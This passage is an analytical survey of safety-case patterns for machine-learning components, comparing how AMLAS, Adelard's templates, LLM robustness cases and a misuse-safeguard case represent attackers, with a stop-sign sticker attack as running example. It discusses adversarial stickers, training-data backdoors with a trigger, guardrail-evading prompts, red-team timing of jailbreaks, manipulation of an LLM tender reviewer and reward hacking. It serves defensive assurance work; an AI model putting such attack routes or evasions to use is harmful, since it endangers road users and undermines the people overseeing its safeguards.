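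Bandur and colleagues say their method is not a full security analysis. It finds attacks by questioning what the safety argument contains, so a safety argument with little detail gives the analyst little to question. They leave for future work a comparison with the approach that treats safety and security as equals.

Nigam and colleagues keep the safety and security models separate and pass information between them. The safety engineers use GSN, and the security engineers use attack-defence trees, in which the root is the attacker's aim, the branches are ways to achieve it, and countermeasures attach to the attacks they block. Plain GSN text is hard for a program to interpret, so the safety engineers label each hazard with its impact, the component involved, and a guideword such as "trigger" or "stop". Software can then turn the safety argument into a first draft of the attack tree.

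In the airbag example, the GSN safety argument includes the voter only under the hazard of accidental inflation, but the draft tree has attacks on the voter in both branches, because disabling the voter also stops the airbag from inflating in a crash. The security engineers then add their own attacks and countermeasures to the draft.

Their conclusions go back to the safety case as numbers. Each GSN argument has a degree of belief $B$, disbelief $D$ and uncertainty $U$, which add up to 1, and a weight $w$ expresses how much security matters. In the worked example, $B=0.70$, $D=0.20$, $U=0.10$ and $w=2$. If nobody has assessed security, the method divides belief and disbelief by $1+w$ and moves the remainder to uncertainty:

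$$B_1=\frac{0.70}{3}\approx0.23,\qquad D_1=\frac{0.20}{3}\approx0.07,\qquad U_1\approx0.70$$

An assessment that finds the risk acceptable raises belief to 0.90, and one that finds it unacceptable raises disbelief to about 0.73.

The best part of this proposal is that a missing security assessment visibly lowers confidence, so a team can't keep a high score by skipping the assessment. The other updates are harder to defend. A favourable security assessment reduces disbelief from 0.20 to 0.07 even if all of that disbelief came from poor test results in fog, which the security engineers never examined. Nigam and colleagues present the formula as a simple illustration that others could replace, and a developer shouldn't put its outputs in a safety case as if they were measurements.

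Warg and Skoglund's patterns also separate safety from security, but join them within GSN. Each has its own module, and an "interplay" module records where one depends on the other. In their case study, a safety goal states that a car may activate automated driving only on certified roads. The car relies on satellite positioning to identify the road, so a security goal requires protection against false signals. A link from the safety goal to the security goal shows the dependency, and the developers repeat the link at each level of the design as they refine both goals.

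### Expertise and size

Nigam and colleagues doubt, with good reason, that a single model for both safety and security is practical, because safety engineers can't be expected to produce a deep security analysis and security engineers have their own methods. A merged case could also hide who judged each claim. If a braking specialist approves a claim about stickers, the diagram looks the same as if an expert in attacks on image classifiers had approved it.

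However, keeping the experts apart also causes problems. Safety and security teams may discover late in a project that their designs conflict, for example because a security check delays a message that the brakes need. Netkachova and Bloomfield add that customers don't want to pay twice for assurance. Sometimes one measure serves both purposes. A cryptographic code that detects forged messages also detects accidentally corrupted ones, so the system may not need a separate checksum.

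In the TIGARS Hazop, safety and security specialists examined the same architecture together. This suggests a reasonable division of labour in which the teams find the dependencies through a shared analysis, and each can then write its own argument for the claims it understands.

Size is a harder problem. Warg and Skoglund warn that arguments covering several concerns can become unwieldy and incomprehensible. Two concerns have only one interaction to argue about, but five have 10 possible pairs, or 26 possible combinations if groups of three or more can also interact. Warg and Skoglund address this with a regular structure and a limited number of defined points where the concerns meet. This should keep a case with two concerns manageable, though a reviewer still has to move between modules to follow one line of reasoning.

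For the stop-sign detector, two linked arguments are the best choice unless the team is so small that the same people would write both. The claim about stickers belongs in the safety argument, next to the other tests of the detector. Claims about who can replace the car's software or alter stored training images belong in the security argument, where specialists can maintain them. GSN represents the link with a symbol called an away goal, which repeats a goal supported in another module and names that module.

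The two teams have to keep such links up to date. Suppose the safety argument cites the security team's claim that nobody can install unauthorised software, and the security team later narrows it to attackers without physical access to the car. If the away goal keeps the old wording, the safety case will still appear to cover a dishonest mechanic. Each link should therefore record the version of the security claim and its threat model, and if either changes, the teams should reopen every safety goal that depends on it.

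## Other argument patterns for learned components and how each represents an attacker

Between 2021 and 2026, researchers published five alternatives to AMLAS's argument patterns for learned components. They start from different top claims and rely on different evidence. Two are for autonomous vehicles and robots, and three are mainly for language models and other general AI systems, but the stop-sign detector is still a useful test of how well each one can represent an attacker.

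### Weighting failures by expected use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, wrote CAE templates whose central claim is about a probability. The top claim for the component is that object detection is safe enough. They replace this with claims about separate properties and develop only the one about reliability, which they split into four tasks: classifying a new object, locating it, doing so in time, and tracking it afterwards. Only classification has a full argument. Its claim is that, with a stated level of confidence, the chance of misclassifying the next input is below a limit taken from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

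To estimate that chance, they divide the possible inputs into small regions called cells. Each cell should be small enough that every input in it has the same correct label. Let $\lambda_i$ be the share of inputs in cell $i$ that the model gets wrong, and $Op_i$ the probability that the next input in real use falls in that cell. The overall chance of a misclassification is then

$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

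The evidence for $\lambda_i$ comes from testing many small variations of an image, and the evidence for $Op_i$ comes from data on how people use the system. Here is an invented example for the stop-sign detector, with the cells gathered into three groups:

| Group of cells | Share of signs met | Failure rate | Contribution to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs in good weather | 90% | 0.1% | 0.090% |
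| Clean signs in rain or fog | 9.9% | 2% | 0.198% |
| Signs with stickers on them | 0.1% | 60% | 0.060% |
| All signs | 100% | | 0.348% |

The detector misses most signs with stickers, but these signs contribute least to the total because they are rare. If stickers only land on signs by accident, the developer should work on rain and fog first.

An attacker changes the weights. If someone puts stickers on a share $q$ of the signs that a car meets, the estimate becomes

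$$\lambda(q)=(1-q)\times0.348\%+q\times60\%$$

With $q$ at 1%, the failure rate rises to about 0.94%, nearly three times the original figure. At the junction the attacker targets, $q$ is 1 and the rate is 60%. Even 60% may be too low, because it is an average over inputs that Dong and colleagues assume are spread evenly within each cell. An attacker who can search a cell will choose an input that fails. If the cells for that junction contain one workable arrangement of stickers, the failure rate there could be close to 100%, while the developer's estimate for all signs would still be 0.348%.

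They deliberately chose averages over worst cases, arguing that hardly any model is perfect in the worst case and every practical application tolerates some risk, so it is more useful to know how common failures are. I would accept this for fog, but their own comparison of methods gives a reason for caution about attackers. They estimated that a fraction of only $5.85\times10^{-19}$ of the variations in the cell around one image of a handwritten digit fooled an ordinary network. Yet an attack algorithm found a failure at a distance of 0.315, just outside the cell's radius of 0.3, and a formal verification tool couldn't prove that the cell itself was free of failures.

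The classification result is a bound with a confidence level, so the statistics need checking too. In their simplest example, with points in a square as inputs, the estimate is 0.489% and the reported upper bound is 0.490%. That bound matches their formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.9%.

Weighting by expected use can also count against a defence. In a trial with a small wheeled robot that recognised five signs, adversarial training cut the detector's average precision on stop signs from 0.99 to 0.79. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of ordinary accuracy may make the model less reliable overall. A team worried about attackers might still want adversarial training, but they would have to change the weights to justify it with this formula.

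The method has particular difficulty with backdoors. Some cells contain no labelled data, and the basic version labels such a cell by vote, treating the model's most frequent output there as correct. Suppose a poisoned detector misses every stop sign with a yellow square, and no labelled image shows one. The vote would then make "no stop sign" the correct label, and the cell would get a failure rate near zero. Dong and colleagues recognise that the vote fails where a model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions, but someone has to find the regions first. The version for images avoids the vote by building cells around existing images, so it would probably have no cell for the yellow square.

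Dong and colleagues include security in the template as a sub-case but leave it undeveloped, so a reviewer can at least see that it is empty. The reliability branch cites robustness evidence and counts "adversarial examples", but it uses that term for any misclassified variation of an image, whether or not anyone would go looking for it. A reader could therefore wrongly think that the branch already covers attackers.

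### Adelard's templates and their defeaters

The top claim in Adelard's templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is that the system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and colleagues replace it with the claim that the system meets its safety requirements, at deployment and in the future. A side claim is that the requirements capture all the necessary safety behaviour. A template for requirements supports this side claim with an argument that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

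Other templates cover hazard analysis, changes to the system, a sensor that uses machine learning, and a safety monitor. The argument for the sensor rests on real and simulated trials and on how the developers built and checked it. The monitor has guards that check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, along with recovery actions. In the self-driving car, these guards might detect thick fog, a dead camera and a speed too high for an approaching junction. A sticker on a stop sign would not affect the weather or the camera, so only the behaviour guard could help, and only if it had data about the junction from a map or another sensor.

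These templates differ from AMLAS mainly in their use of defeaters, or stated reasons for doubt. The person writing the case starts with a claim, adds the doubts about it to the diagram, and answers each one with new evidence, a changed claim or a reason why it doesn't apply. A side claim has to justify how any remaining doubt affects confidence in the original claim. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating that confidence as a research topic, and expect it to be a qualitative judgement in many cases.

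They collected defeaters at two workshops in 2020, with people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and outside experts on autonomous systems. The table for the requirements template lists 18, including requirements that are hard to trace to any part of a neural network, operators who defer too readily to the machine, contractual problems and sensors that drift out of calibration. None of the 18 mentions an attacker. The closest is that it is impossible to identify all hazardous events, and the suggested remedy is to look for accident sequences in simulation. The simulation would cover an attack such as putting stickers on signs only if somebody had thought to include it.

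Bloomfield and colleagues do mention attackers in their description of how people will use the vehicle. They say that "non-friendly actors" may be present and that the vehicle should be reasonably resilient to attack, but that a specific deployment may need further threat analysis. This is a fair limit on scope for a generic template, and it leaves the threat model to the template's user.

A remark about formal verification could mislead that user. The paper concludes that methods for testing a model's response to subtle changes in its input add limited confidence, and that the risk from such changes is very small in practice for autonomous vehicles. That may be right, but it doesn't apply to a sticker, which is not a subtle change.

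Every defeater from the workshops fit within the existing structure of the case, which Bloomfield and colleagues take as some assurance that the structure is sound. This is weak assurance about attackers, because if workshop participants don't raise attacks, their defeaters will fit even a structure that has no place for attacks.

A developer can easily add the missing defeater, but answering it is harder. It would challenge the claim that the detector's requirements are complete, and might read "Someone can choose a sticker that makes the detector miss a sign, and no requirement covers this". In Adelard's worked examples, the answers are mostly more tests, clearer requirements and monitors, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that an answer may only reduce a defeater's impact. More tests on randomly placed stickers would barely reduce this one's impact, given how often defences have failed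 against adaptive attackers. A requirement such as MLR3 would let the argument address this doubt explicitly, and a guard that uses a map would offer some protection while MLR3 remains unproven.

### Counter-claims that stay in the diagram

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) put attackers in the top claim of two example GSN cases for large language models (LLMs). One case argues that a system that translates and generates code is robust to adversarial attacks, and the other makes a similar claim for tasks in ordinary language. They wrote the cases partly to help developers show compliance with the EU AI Act, including Article 15(5).

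They divide the protection into five layers of guardrails:

- access controls and warnings before the user submits anything
- filters on the input
- training that makes the model itself refuse or resist
- filters on the output
- help for the user, or for other software, in checking the output before relying on it.

A sixth layer manages the other five over time and includes the assurance case itself. The assurance case for code uses checks for common security flaws and tests that a translated program still does the same thing as the original. The assurance case for ordinary language separates attacks that people write from those that programs generate, and uses filters to counter each.

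They draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. As with redundant sensors, a developer shouldn't multiply the layers' failure rates together, because an adaptive attacker looks for inputs that get past every layer.

The diagrams also contain counter-claims, which state how an attack could defeat a goal. In the code case, one counter-claim is that attackers may switch contexts or introduce complicated cases that the guardrails don't fully cover. Some counter-claims lead to new guardrails, and others stay open because nobody has a good answer yet. Readers can see the known weaknesses next to the claims they could undermine, which would be useful in any of the detector's arguments.

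A companion paper, *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024), proposes keeping these entries current by linking the diagram to an ontology, a machine-readable description of attacks, defences and the relations between them. An entry might record that one type of prompt succeeds half the time against a particular model. If a new experiment changes the figure, software can find the affected parts of the argument. This saves clerical work, but the stored figure applies only to the attack and model tested. It is weak evidence about an attacker who has since improved the attack, and it stays the same until somebody runs another test. Both papers illustrate the approach with sketches, and Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues leave trials on real systems for later.

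#### Accidents that count as attacks

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues define an attack as any input that may lead to output the developer of the model or system did not intend. This explicitly includes accidental failures. Adversaries can be criminals, security researchers, curious users or people whose wording triggers such output by accident.

Their reason is that motives are often ambiguous. A log of prompts rarely shows why a person typed something, and a harmful answer needs investigating whatever the motive. The definition therefore works well for recording incidents and deciding which guardrail to repair.

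The definition is a poor basis for measuring robustness. Suppose a system receives a million ordinary prompts, 1,000 of which accidentally produce unintended output, and 100 deliberate attacks, 90 of which succeed. An improved filter then prevents 900 of the accidents and none of the successful attacks. The number of successful "attacks" under the definition falls from 1,090 to 190, a drop of more than 80%, although deliberate attackers succeed as often as before. A developer who adopts the definition should at least report accidents and deliberate attacks separately, using deliberate tests to measure the latter, because the developer can't determine motives from the logs.

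The definition is also too narrow because it counts only inputs to a finished model as attacks. Tampering with training data to plant a backdoor is therefore not an attack, although a prompt that later triggers the backdoor is. A safety case that followed the definition strictly could include a counter-claim about the prompt but not about a contractor who planted the backdoor.

#### The premise that some attacks will succeed

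Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed, because developers can't map all of a language model's weaknesses in advance and because people use these systems repeatedly and for many purposes. Even if only one conversation in 100,000 leads to a successful attack, a million conversations will produce about ten, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000.

On this view, the strength of the case depends on how well the system copes with successful attacks. A top goal of being robust to adversarial attacks could therefore mislead, because many readers would take it to mean that attacks fail. A better goal would limit the harm, for example "No successful attack leads to {serious harm}, and the developer repairs the guardrail within {period}".

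How far a developer can rely on repairing a system after an attack depends on the system. A chatbot's developer can often correct a filter after a bad answer, before much harm results. With the stop-sign detector, an attacker's first success may cause a collision, so the safety case needs protection that already works when the detector misses a sign.

### A library of templates for AI systems

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer the most general of these designs in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies, sorted the claims, arguments and evidence into types, and built four patterns from them. The patterns are for systems whose dangerous abilities emerge only in testing, systems that have no correct answers to compare against, systems that change often, and decisions that depend on numerical thresholds. A top claim in the first pattern is "AI system X is safe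 for interaction tasks in context C under control K", which a developer supports by combining arguments about controls, causes of failure and remaining risk.

The library has no separate type of claim about resisting attack. It covers attackers mainly through the types of evidence it lists, which include adversarial testing and red-teaming (trying to defeat a system on its owner's behalf) alongside functional and stress tests. A developer could use the library to write a good argument about sticker attacks, but could also complete the pattern with a few adversarial tests and no statement of who the attacker is.

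In a control argument, the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it. One premise of the example control argument is that nobody will steal the model's weights. That premise concerns the developer's security and has its own attackers and evidence, so in a case with linked safety and security arguments, it belongs in an away goal that the security team supports.

The other is the intrinsic argument, that the system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The supporting evidence in the example is that training makes the model refuse disallowed requests across the tested scenarios. Those refusals don't show that the model lacks the ability to cause harm, and someone who modifies the model may remove them. The evidence supports a much narrower claim, that the unmodified model refuses the disallowed requests in the test.

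Lee and colleagues applied the pattern for systems without correct answers to a pilot in which a language model replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. The claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, they reported inconsistency of 2.8% with one person and the model, and 3.0% with two people. If these are percentages of the 200 tenders, the difference is less than half a tender.

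Their definition of risk for the pilot includes security, but they report no measure of it. A supplier could attack the model by writing a tender to influence it instead of the human reviewer. The synthetic tenders couldn't reveal this attack because nobody who wrote them stood to gain from a high score. Comparing the model with human reviewers also hides the problem, because a text that manipulates one may have no effect on the other.

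### Arguing from an attacker's effort

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a more specific example of a threshold argument, one in which the attacker is central. They consider a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if nothing stopped it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rest on a model's inability to do harm from those that rest on measures to control it. Because the assistant is able to help cause such harm, its developer has to argue from the control measures.

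The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold. Three claims support it: that the assistant adds to the risk only by helping novices along one specified route to harm, that the risk along that route stays below the threshold if the developer maintains the safeguards and follows certain policies, and that the safeguards will remain in place and effective.

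Most of the evidence concerns the second claim. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, while the developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed. Banning accounts would constantly interrupt this work, so a separate test estimates how long a ban delays an attacker, and the developer adds that delay to the results.

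The developer then converts time into risk. In a simplified form, let $N$ be the number of people who make an attempt in a year, $w(t)$ the share willing to spend $t$ weeks on it, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after $t$ weeks with an unprotected assistant. If the safeguards cost everyone $d$ weeks, the expected number of successes is

$$N\sum_t w(t)\,p(t-d)$$

Suppose 900 people would spend four weeks and 100 would spend 12, and the chance of success is 1% after four weeks, 3% after eight and 5% after 12. With an unprotected assistant, $9+5=14$ people succeed. If the safeguards delay each person by four weeks, the first group has no time left and the second has eight weeks, so three people succeed. If one person would have succeeded without any assistant, the assistant adds two successes a year instead of 13. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to survey experts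 for many of them, so the estimate could be far less certain than the red team's timings.

This design makes better use of a test record than a claim that nobody found a failure. The red team is expected to succeed eventually, and the argument depends on how long that takes. The case also includes several explicit premises that other patterns leave out, including that red-team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices and have comparable resources and good incentives, and that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in use. A backdoor that switched off the safeguards would make this last premise false, so data tampering fits in the argument, even though Clymer and colleagues don't discuss it there.

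The premise about competence compares individuals, but attackers can share what they find. If one person in the thousand publishes a method that works for everyone, $d$ falls to almost nothing and the assistant again adds 13 successes a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose policies for after release. The red team keeps searching for such methods, using social media and black markets as real users would, and the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the threshold. They use one month as a placeholder for the time this takes, and require an upper bound on the risk if the safeguards suddenly fail during that month. In the example, a month without safeguards would add about one success.

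For the stop-sign detector, a developer could borrow the idea of measuring effort, but the policies transfer less well. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign has no account to ban. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper also updates its models every 24 hours, which would be hard to match in cars whose software needs new safety tests after every change.

### Fixed structures and lists of doubts

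| Design | Top claim | How the argument divides | Main evidence | Place of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Object detection is safe enough | By property, then by job, then by step of the estimate | Local failure rates weighted by expected use | An undeveloped branch on security |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | The system is acceptably safe | Requirements met now and in future | Reviews, trials and analysis, with answers to defeaters | Further analysis by the user; any defeater that someone raises |
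| Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues | The system is robust to adversarial attacks | By task, type of attack and guardrail | Tests and filters | The top claim and the counter-claims |
| Lee and colleagues | Varies with the pattern | By type of argument | Tests, comparisons, expert judgement and monitoring | Mostly adversarial testing, as one kind of evidence |
| Clymer and colleagues | Safeguards keep added risk below a threshold | Scope, level of risk, upkeep of safeguards | Time the red team needs, converted into risk | The threat model, the risk estimate and the policies after release |

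Because Dong and colleagues' template has a fixed structure, an assessor can compare the numbers from different developers who use it and can see the gap that each case will have under security. Someone new to safety cases can also build much of a case by working through the branches in order, although the template covers only the questions that Dong and colleagues thought of.

A list of doubts can include an attack that nobody knew about when the template was published. Its quality depends heavily on who writes it, though, and there is no clear point at which it is complete. An assessor can check that every defeater has an answer, but can't tell whether any defeaters are missing. Long lists also take time to maintain, and a team under pressure may dismiss difficult entries as "not applicable".

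The two approaches work best together. The structure should contain a goal about deliberate interference that cites a threat model and that a developer can't delete without giving a reason. Beneath this goal, the team can keep an open list of counter-claims, written with at least one person who knows the research on attacks. For the detector, an entry might record that a newly published sticker design prevents a similar model from detecting stop signs at 20 metres, along with the date, the investigator's name, and the software releases not yet tested against the design.

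## What happened when the patterns were applied

Worked cases are a useful check on criticism based only on reading the patterns, because a team can fill a gap in a pattern without being told to. Two published cases follow AMLAS closely, and two more papers extend argument patterns to other kinds of learned component.

### A pedestrian emergency brake

The most informative case is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), in which Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and its complete safety case. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors. They filled in the patterns for all six stages and produced the 34 documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS requires. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

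The radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it finds one, a YOLO model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the combined confidence is high enough.

The detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. It must also miss a pedestrian no more than once in 99% of sequences of five images. A detector that missed 7% of images independently would fall short, meeting this limit in only about 96% of sequences. But, like MLR1, this requirement still allows a few cases that the detector misses every time.

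Borg and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers from their assurance case. Their hazard analysis follows ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of road vehicles' intended functions, which covers foreseeable misuse but not attacks. They therefore gave security a low priority and say that they don't discuss it, so readers know that the case doesn't cover attacks. But they used the 2021 version of AMLAS, which requires developers to consider adversarial behaviours in stage 6. This independent team produced the log required at that stage and still left attackers out, so the mandatory step was a weaker safeguard than it appears.

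The exclusion also hides a weakness in the design. The anomaly detector is meant to stop the car from braking for "ghosts", so it can only prevent braking, not trigger it. An attacker who wants SMIRK to hit someone could try to fool the YOLO model, or look for clothing whose wearer the YOLO model recognises as a person but the anomaly detector rejects as unfamiliar. The voter in Nigam and colleagues' airbag had the same problem.

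One robustness requirement is that the component shall identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". Read literally, this includes a pedestrian wearing a jacket designed to hide them from the detector. The evidence comes from eight simulated figures. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three of them and kept three others, including the child and the construction worker, for verification. This fairly tests whether the detector copes with unfamiliar people, but provides almost no evidence of how it handles clothes designed to defeat it.

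Even this tiny driving environment led to a large safety case. Borg and colleagues draw three lessons from the work. Simulated data particularly limited the examples of things that aren't pedestrians, which were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Object detection scores are unintuitive, so a team needs training in them. The formula for choosing between candidate models contains important trade-offs, so everyone on the project has to agree on it.

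### Wildfire alerts from space

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a model that would run on small satellites. Two of the four authors worked on AMLAS, and the other two are from Craft Prospect, a company in Glasgow. The model marks the burning pixels in each image, and the satellite sends a short text alert ahead of the much larger image file. According to the University of York's *Assuring autonomy in space*, the project produced a demonstration system, which the team tested in a mission simulator.

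The model must find 95% of real fires above a set intensity, mark no point more than six pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire, and raise no more than 52 false alerts a month. It must meet these requirements across the listed land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons. The limits on missed fires and false alerts match the performance of FIRMS, an existing service that uses NASA satellite data.

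The limit of 52 false alerts a month comes from national data, but the safety case applies it to a deployment in Oregon alone. FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires a month across the United States, of which about 52, or roughly 1%, are false. If Oregon had 250 real fires in a month (an invented number), 52 false alerts would be about 17% of all alerts.

A monthly limit on false alerts also does little to constrain an attacker, who could trigger them all at once. Hawkins and colleagues recognise that false alerts could draw fire crews away from real fires, or lead operators to ignore the system. Fifty false alerts in one evening could be dangerous if a real fire were burning elsewhere, but they would meet the requirement just as fifty spread over a month would, which would be a nuisance. None of the hazards, requirements or robustness conditions mentions an attacker who might do this deliberately.

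On 1,000 labelled test images, the model's fire maps had an average IOU score, which measures overlap with the correct map, of 0.93 across burning and non-burning pixels. Most pixels show no fire, so the score for non-burning pixels is usually close to 1. If it were exactly 1, the score for burning pixels would be 0.86. Because the requirements concern fires rather than pixels, the team also had to convert these scores into counts of missed fires and false alerts.

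A formula generated the labels from the satellite readings, and nobody corrected them by hand. One data requirement is that every image with a fire must have correct labels. Hawkins and colleagues compared labels with images, found a small level of error and accepted it as a common limitation of large datasets. Accepting it is probably harmless if the errors are accidental. But strictly, the data did not meet the requirement, and the argument still cites the evaluation to support the claim that it did. A team that expects some wrong labels also has less reason to investigate ones that somebody planted. The case follows the four AMLAS types of data requirement, so it has no integrity branch that would cover planted labels.

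The training images showed South America in 2018. The team's images of Oregon had no labels, so the team could use them to spot odd behaviour but not to score the model. An early version of the model missed large burning areas. The team fixed this by cutting the training images into smaller tiles, which gave the model more examples of fires that extend past the edge of an image.

UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) announces a talk by a safety engineer at Thales on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. The summary lists hazards from malfunctions and unsuitable operating environments but not from attacks, even though navies have adversaries. However, the summary is only a few bullet points, so it is weak evidence of what the talk covers, and the navy may handle attacks in a separate security process.

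### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning relies on rewards, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples for AMLAS's data stage to examine. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, University of York, 2025) replaces the datasets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The developers don't see the verification plan. The log of erroneous behaviour has to cover sequences of actions, because a single action may look harmless on its own.

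Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. It produced these results:

| Measure | Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 trials | Random verification, 500 trials | Starting near the obstacle, 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
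| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise going back to stage 3. Their illustrative case usefully includes a system failure, which only the harder tests exposed.

The results don't clearly support these verdicts, though. With 250 trials, the 95% margin of error on 57.6% is about six percentage points, so this result doesn't show that the true success rate is below 60%. The internal test doesn't show that it is above 60% either, since its margin is about three points. The second requirement, as written, limits the vehicle to 20 steps in an unsafe zone on every mission, and many missions could exceed that limit even with an average of 15.51.

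The team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle, which gave a success rate of 60.4%. The published formulas for this check swap two states, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions and allow the vehicle to reach its goal in at most 10%. This is probably a misprint, because the reported results fit the intended requirements, but the check supports those requirements only if the formulas were entered correctly.

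Imrie and colleagues don't add an attacker. They discuss reward hacking, in which training produces behaviour that earns rewards in a way the designers didn't want, such as always driving in reverse. This comes from a fault in the reward and can happen without an attacker. In the trials, the obstacle's position is random. Someone who wanted a crash would study the trained vehicle and choose the worst position, but Imrie and colleagues don't search for that position, even in the trials near the obstacle.

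### A car that takes instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two GSN patterns for cars with such models. One is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first. Both patterns divide the argument by driving situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

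Filling in the patterns for a system called SimLingo involved extending a standard automotive hazard analysis, which lists only things that can go wrong, to include safe instructions and their expected outcomes. Whether an instruction is dangerous turned out to depend heavily on the situation. For example, "reverse" is fine in an empty car park but could kill a pedestrian behind the car.

These patterns come closer to covering attacks than AMLAS-RL does, because a person supplies the dangerous input, but a passenger who says "reverse" without looking is making a mistake, not attacking the system. An attacker would word a dangerous instruction so that the model treats it as safe, and testing the model on plainly dangerous instructions would reveal little about how it handles disguised ones. Yu and colleagues leave adversarial instructions to future work. The context for SimLingo's safety case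 includes the statement that other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. This describes the simulator's settings, but a developer who copied it into a case for a real car would be assuming that nobody on the road is trying to cause a crash.

### What illustrative cases can establish

All of these systems ran in simulators or as demonstrators, and Borg and colleagues warn against ever putting SMIRK in a real vehicle. The cases show that people can fill in the patterns for very different systems, and they reveal practical problems that a template doesn't show, such as unlabeled Oregon images. They can't show whether a safety case built from a pattern is more often right than one written from scratch. To find that out, researchers would have to give several teams the same system with a known hidden fault, let only some of them use the pattern, and compare how many find the fault.

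People who illustrate their own method choose the example, know what each placeholder means, and can stop once they have made their point. The SMIRK case avoids most of these problems, but the specialists who inspected its requirements came from the organisations that developed it. None of the four papers describes an assessor with the power to refuse approval, and such an assessor might have asked about the 52 false alerts.

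Leaving attackers out of a research paper is often a sensible way to keep it manageable, so these omissions are only moderate evidence of what a carmaker would do. They still matter because people copy published examples.

### Good practice or form-filling

The SMIRK case contains evidence that copying can work well. Borg and colleagues took most of their requirements from an earlier case on pedestrian detection and improved some of them, for example by replacing the word "sufficient" in several data requirements with something more specific. Specialists who inspected the requirements noticed that none covered pedestrians of different sizes or appearances, and the team added both. So a team that starts from a template can find a missing premise, at least if automotive engineers would think of it.

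Other choices look more like filling in a form. The 93% accuracy threshold comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it with a feasibility study and then in system tests. A feasibility study can show that a detector can reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough. The system tests are more relevant to that question. They also kept a requirement that the data contain images both with and without pedestrians. They acknowledge that object detectors normally get such negative examples anyway, from the background of each picture, and that they included the requirement mainly to match the earlier case and pre-empt questions from assessors, which is one way that forms accumulate requirements.

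Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, argued in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they will look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook evidence against it. In her view, they should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The procedure that Yu and colleagues give for building a safety case illustrates her worry. It starts with a hazard analysis, which is a search for danger. But once the goals are in place, the user's last task is to take each goal at the bottom of the argument, find a suitable item of evidence in the system's documents and attach it. The procedure has no step for evidence that contradicts a goal, or for a goal with no suitable evidence. Yu and colleagues do say that the goals can reveal remaining safety problems, so a thoughtful user would stop at a goal that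 lacks suitable evidence, but someone in a hurry would attach the closest available test report.

One reply to Leveson is that any approval process run by the developer is open to the same bias, and a written argument at least gives an outsider something to challenge. A checklist of test reports can be just as one-sided, and it doesn't show why anyone found it convincing. Another reply is that safety cases can include the search for faults. GSN now has symbols for challenging a claim and marking it as defeated, and Adelard collects defeaters from the start.

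These replies refute the view that safety cases can't work, but they leave much of Leveson's criticism unanswered. Defeaters help only if someone has the time and incentive to write damaging ones, and the person whose product is waiting for approval usually has neither. A manufacturer should therefore have people who don't report to the project's manager attack the argument, and should publish patterns that already include a few hard objections.

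### Language models that fill in patterns

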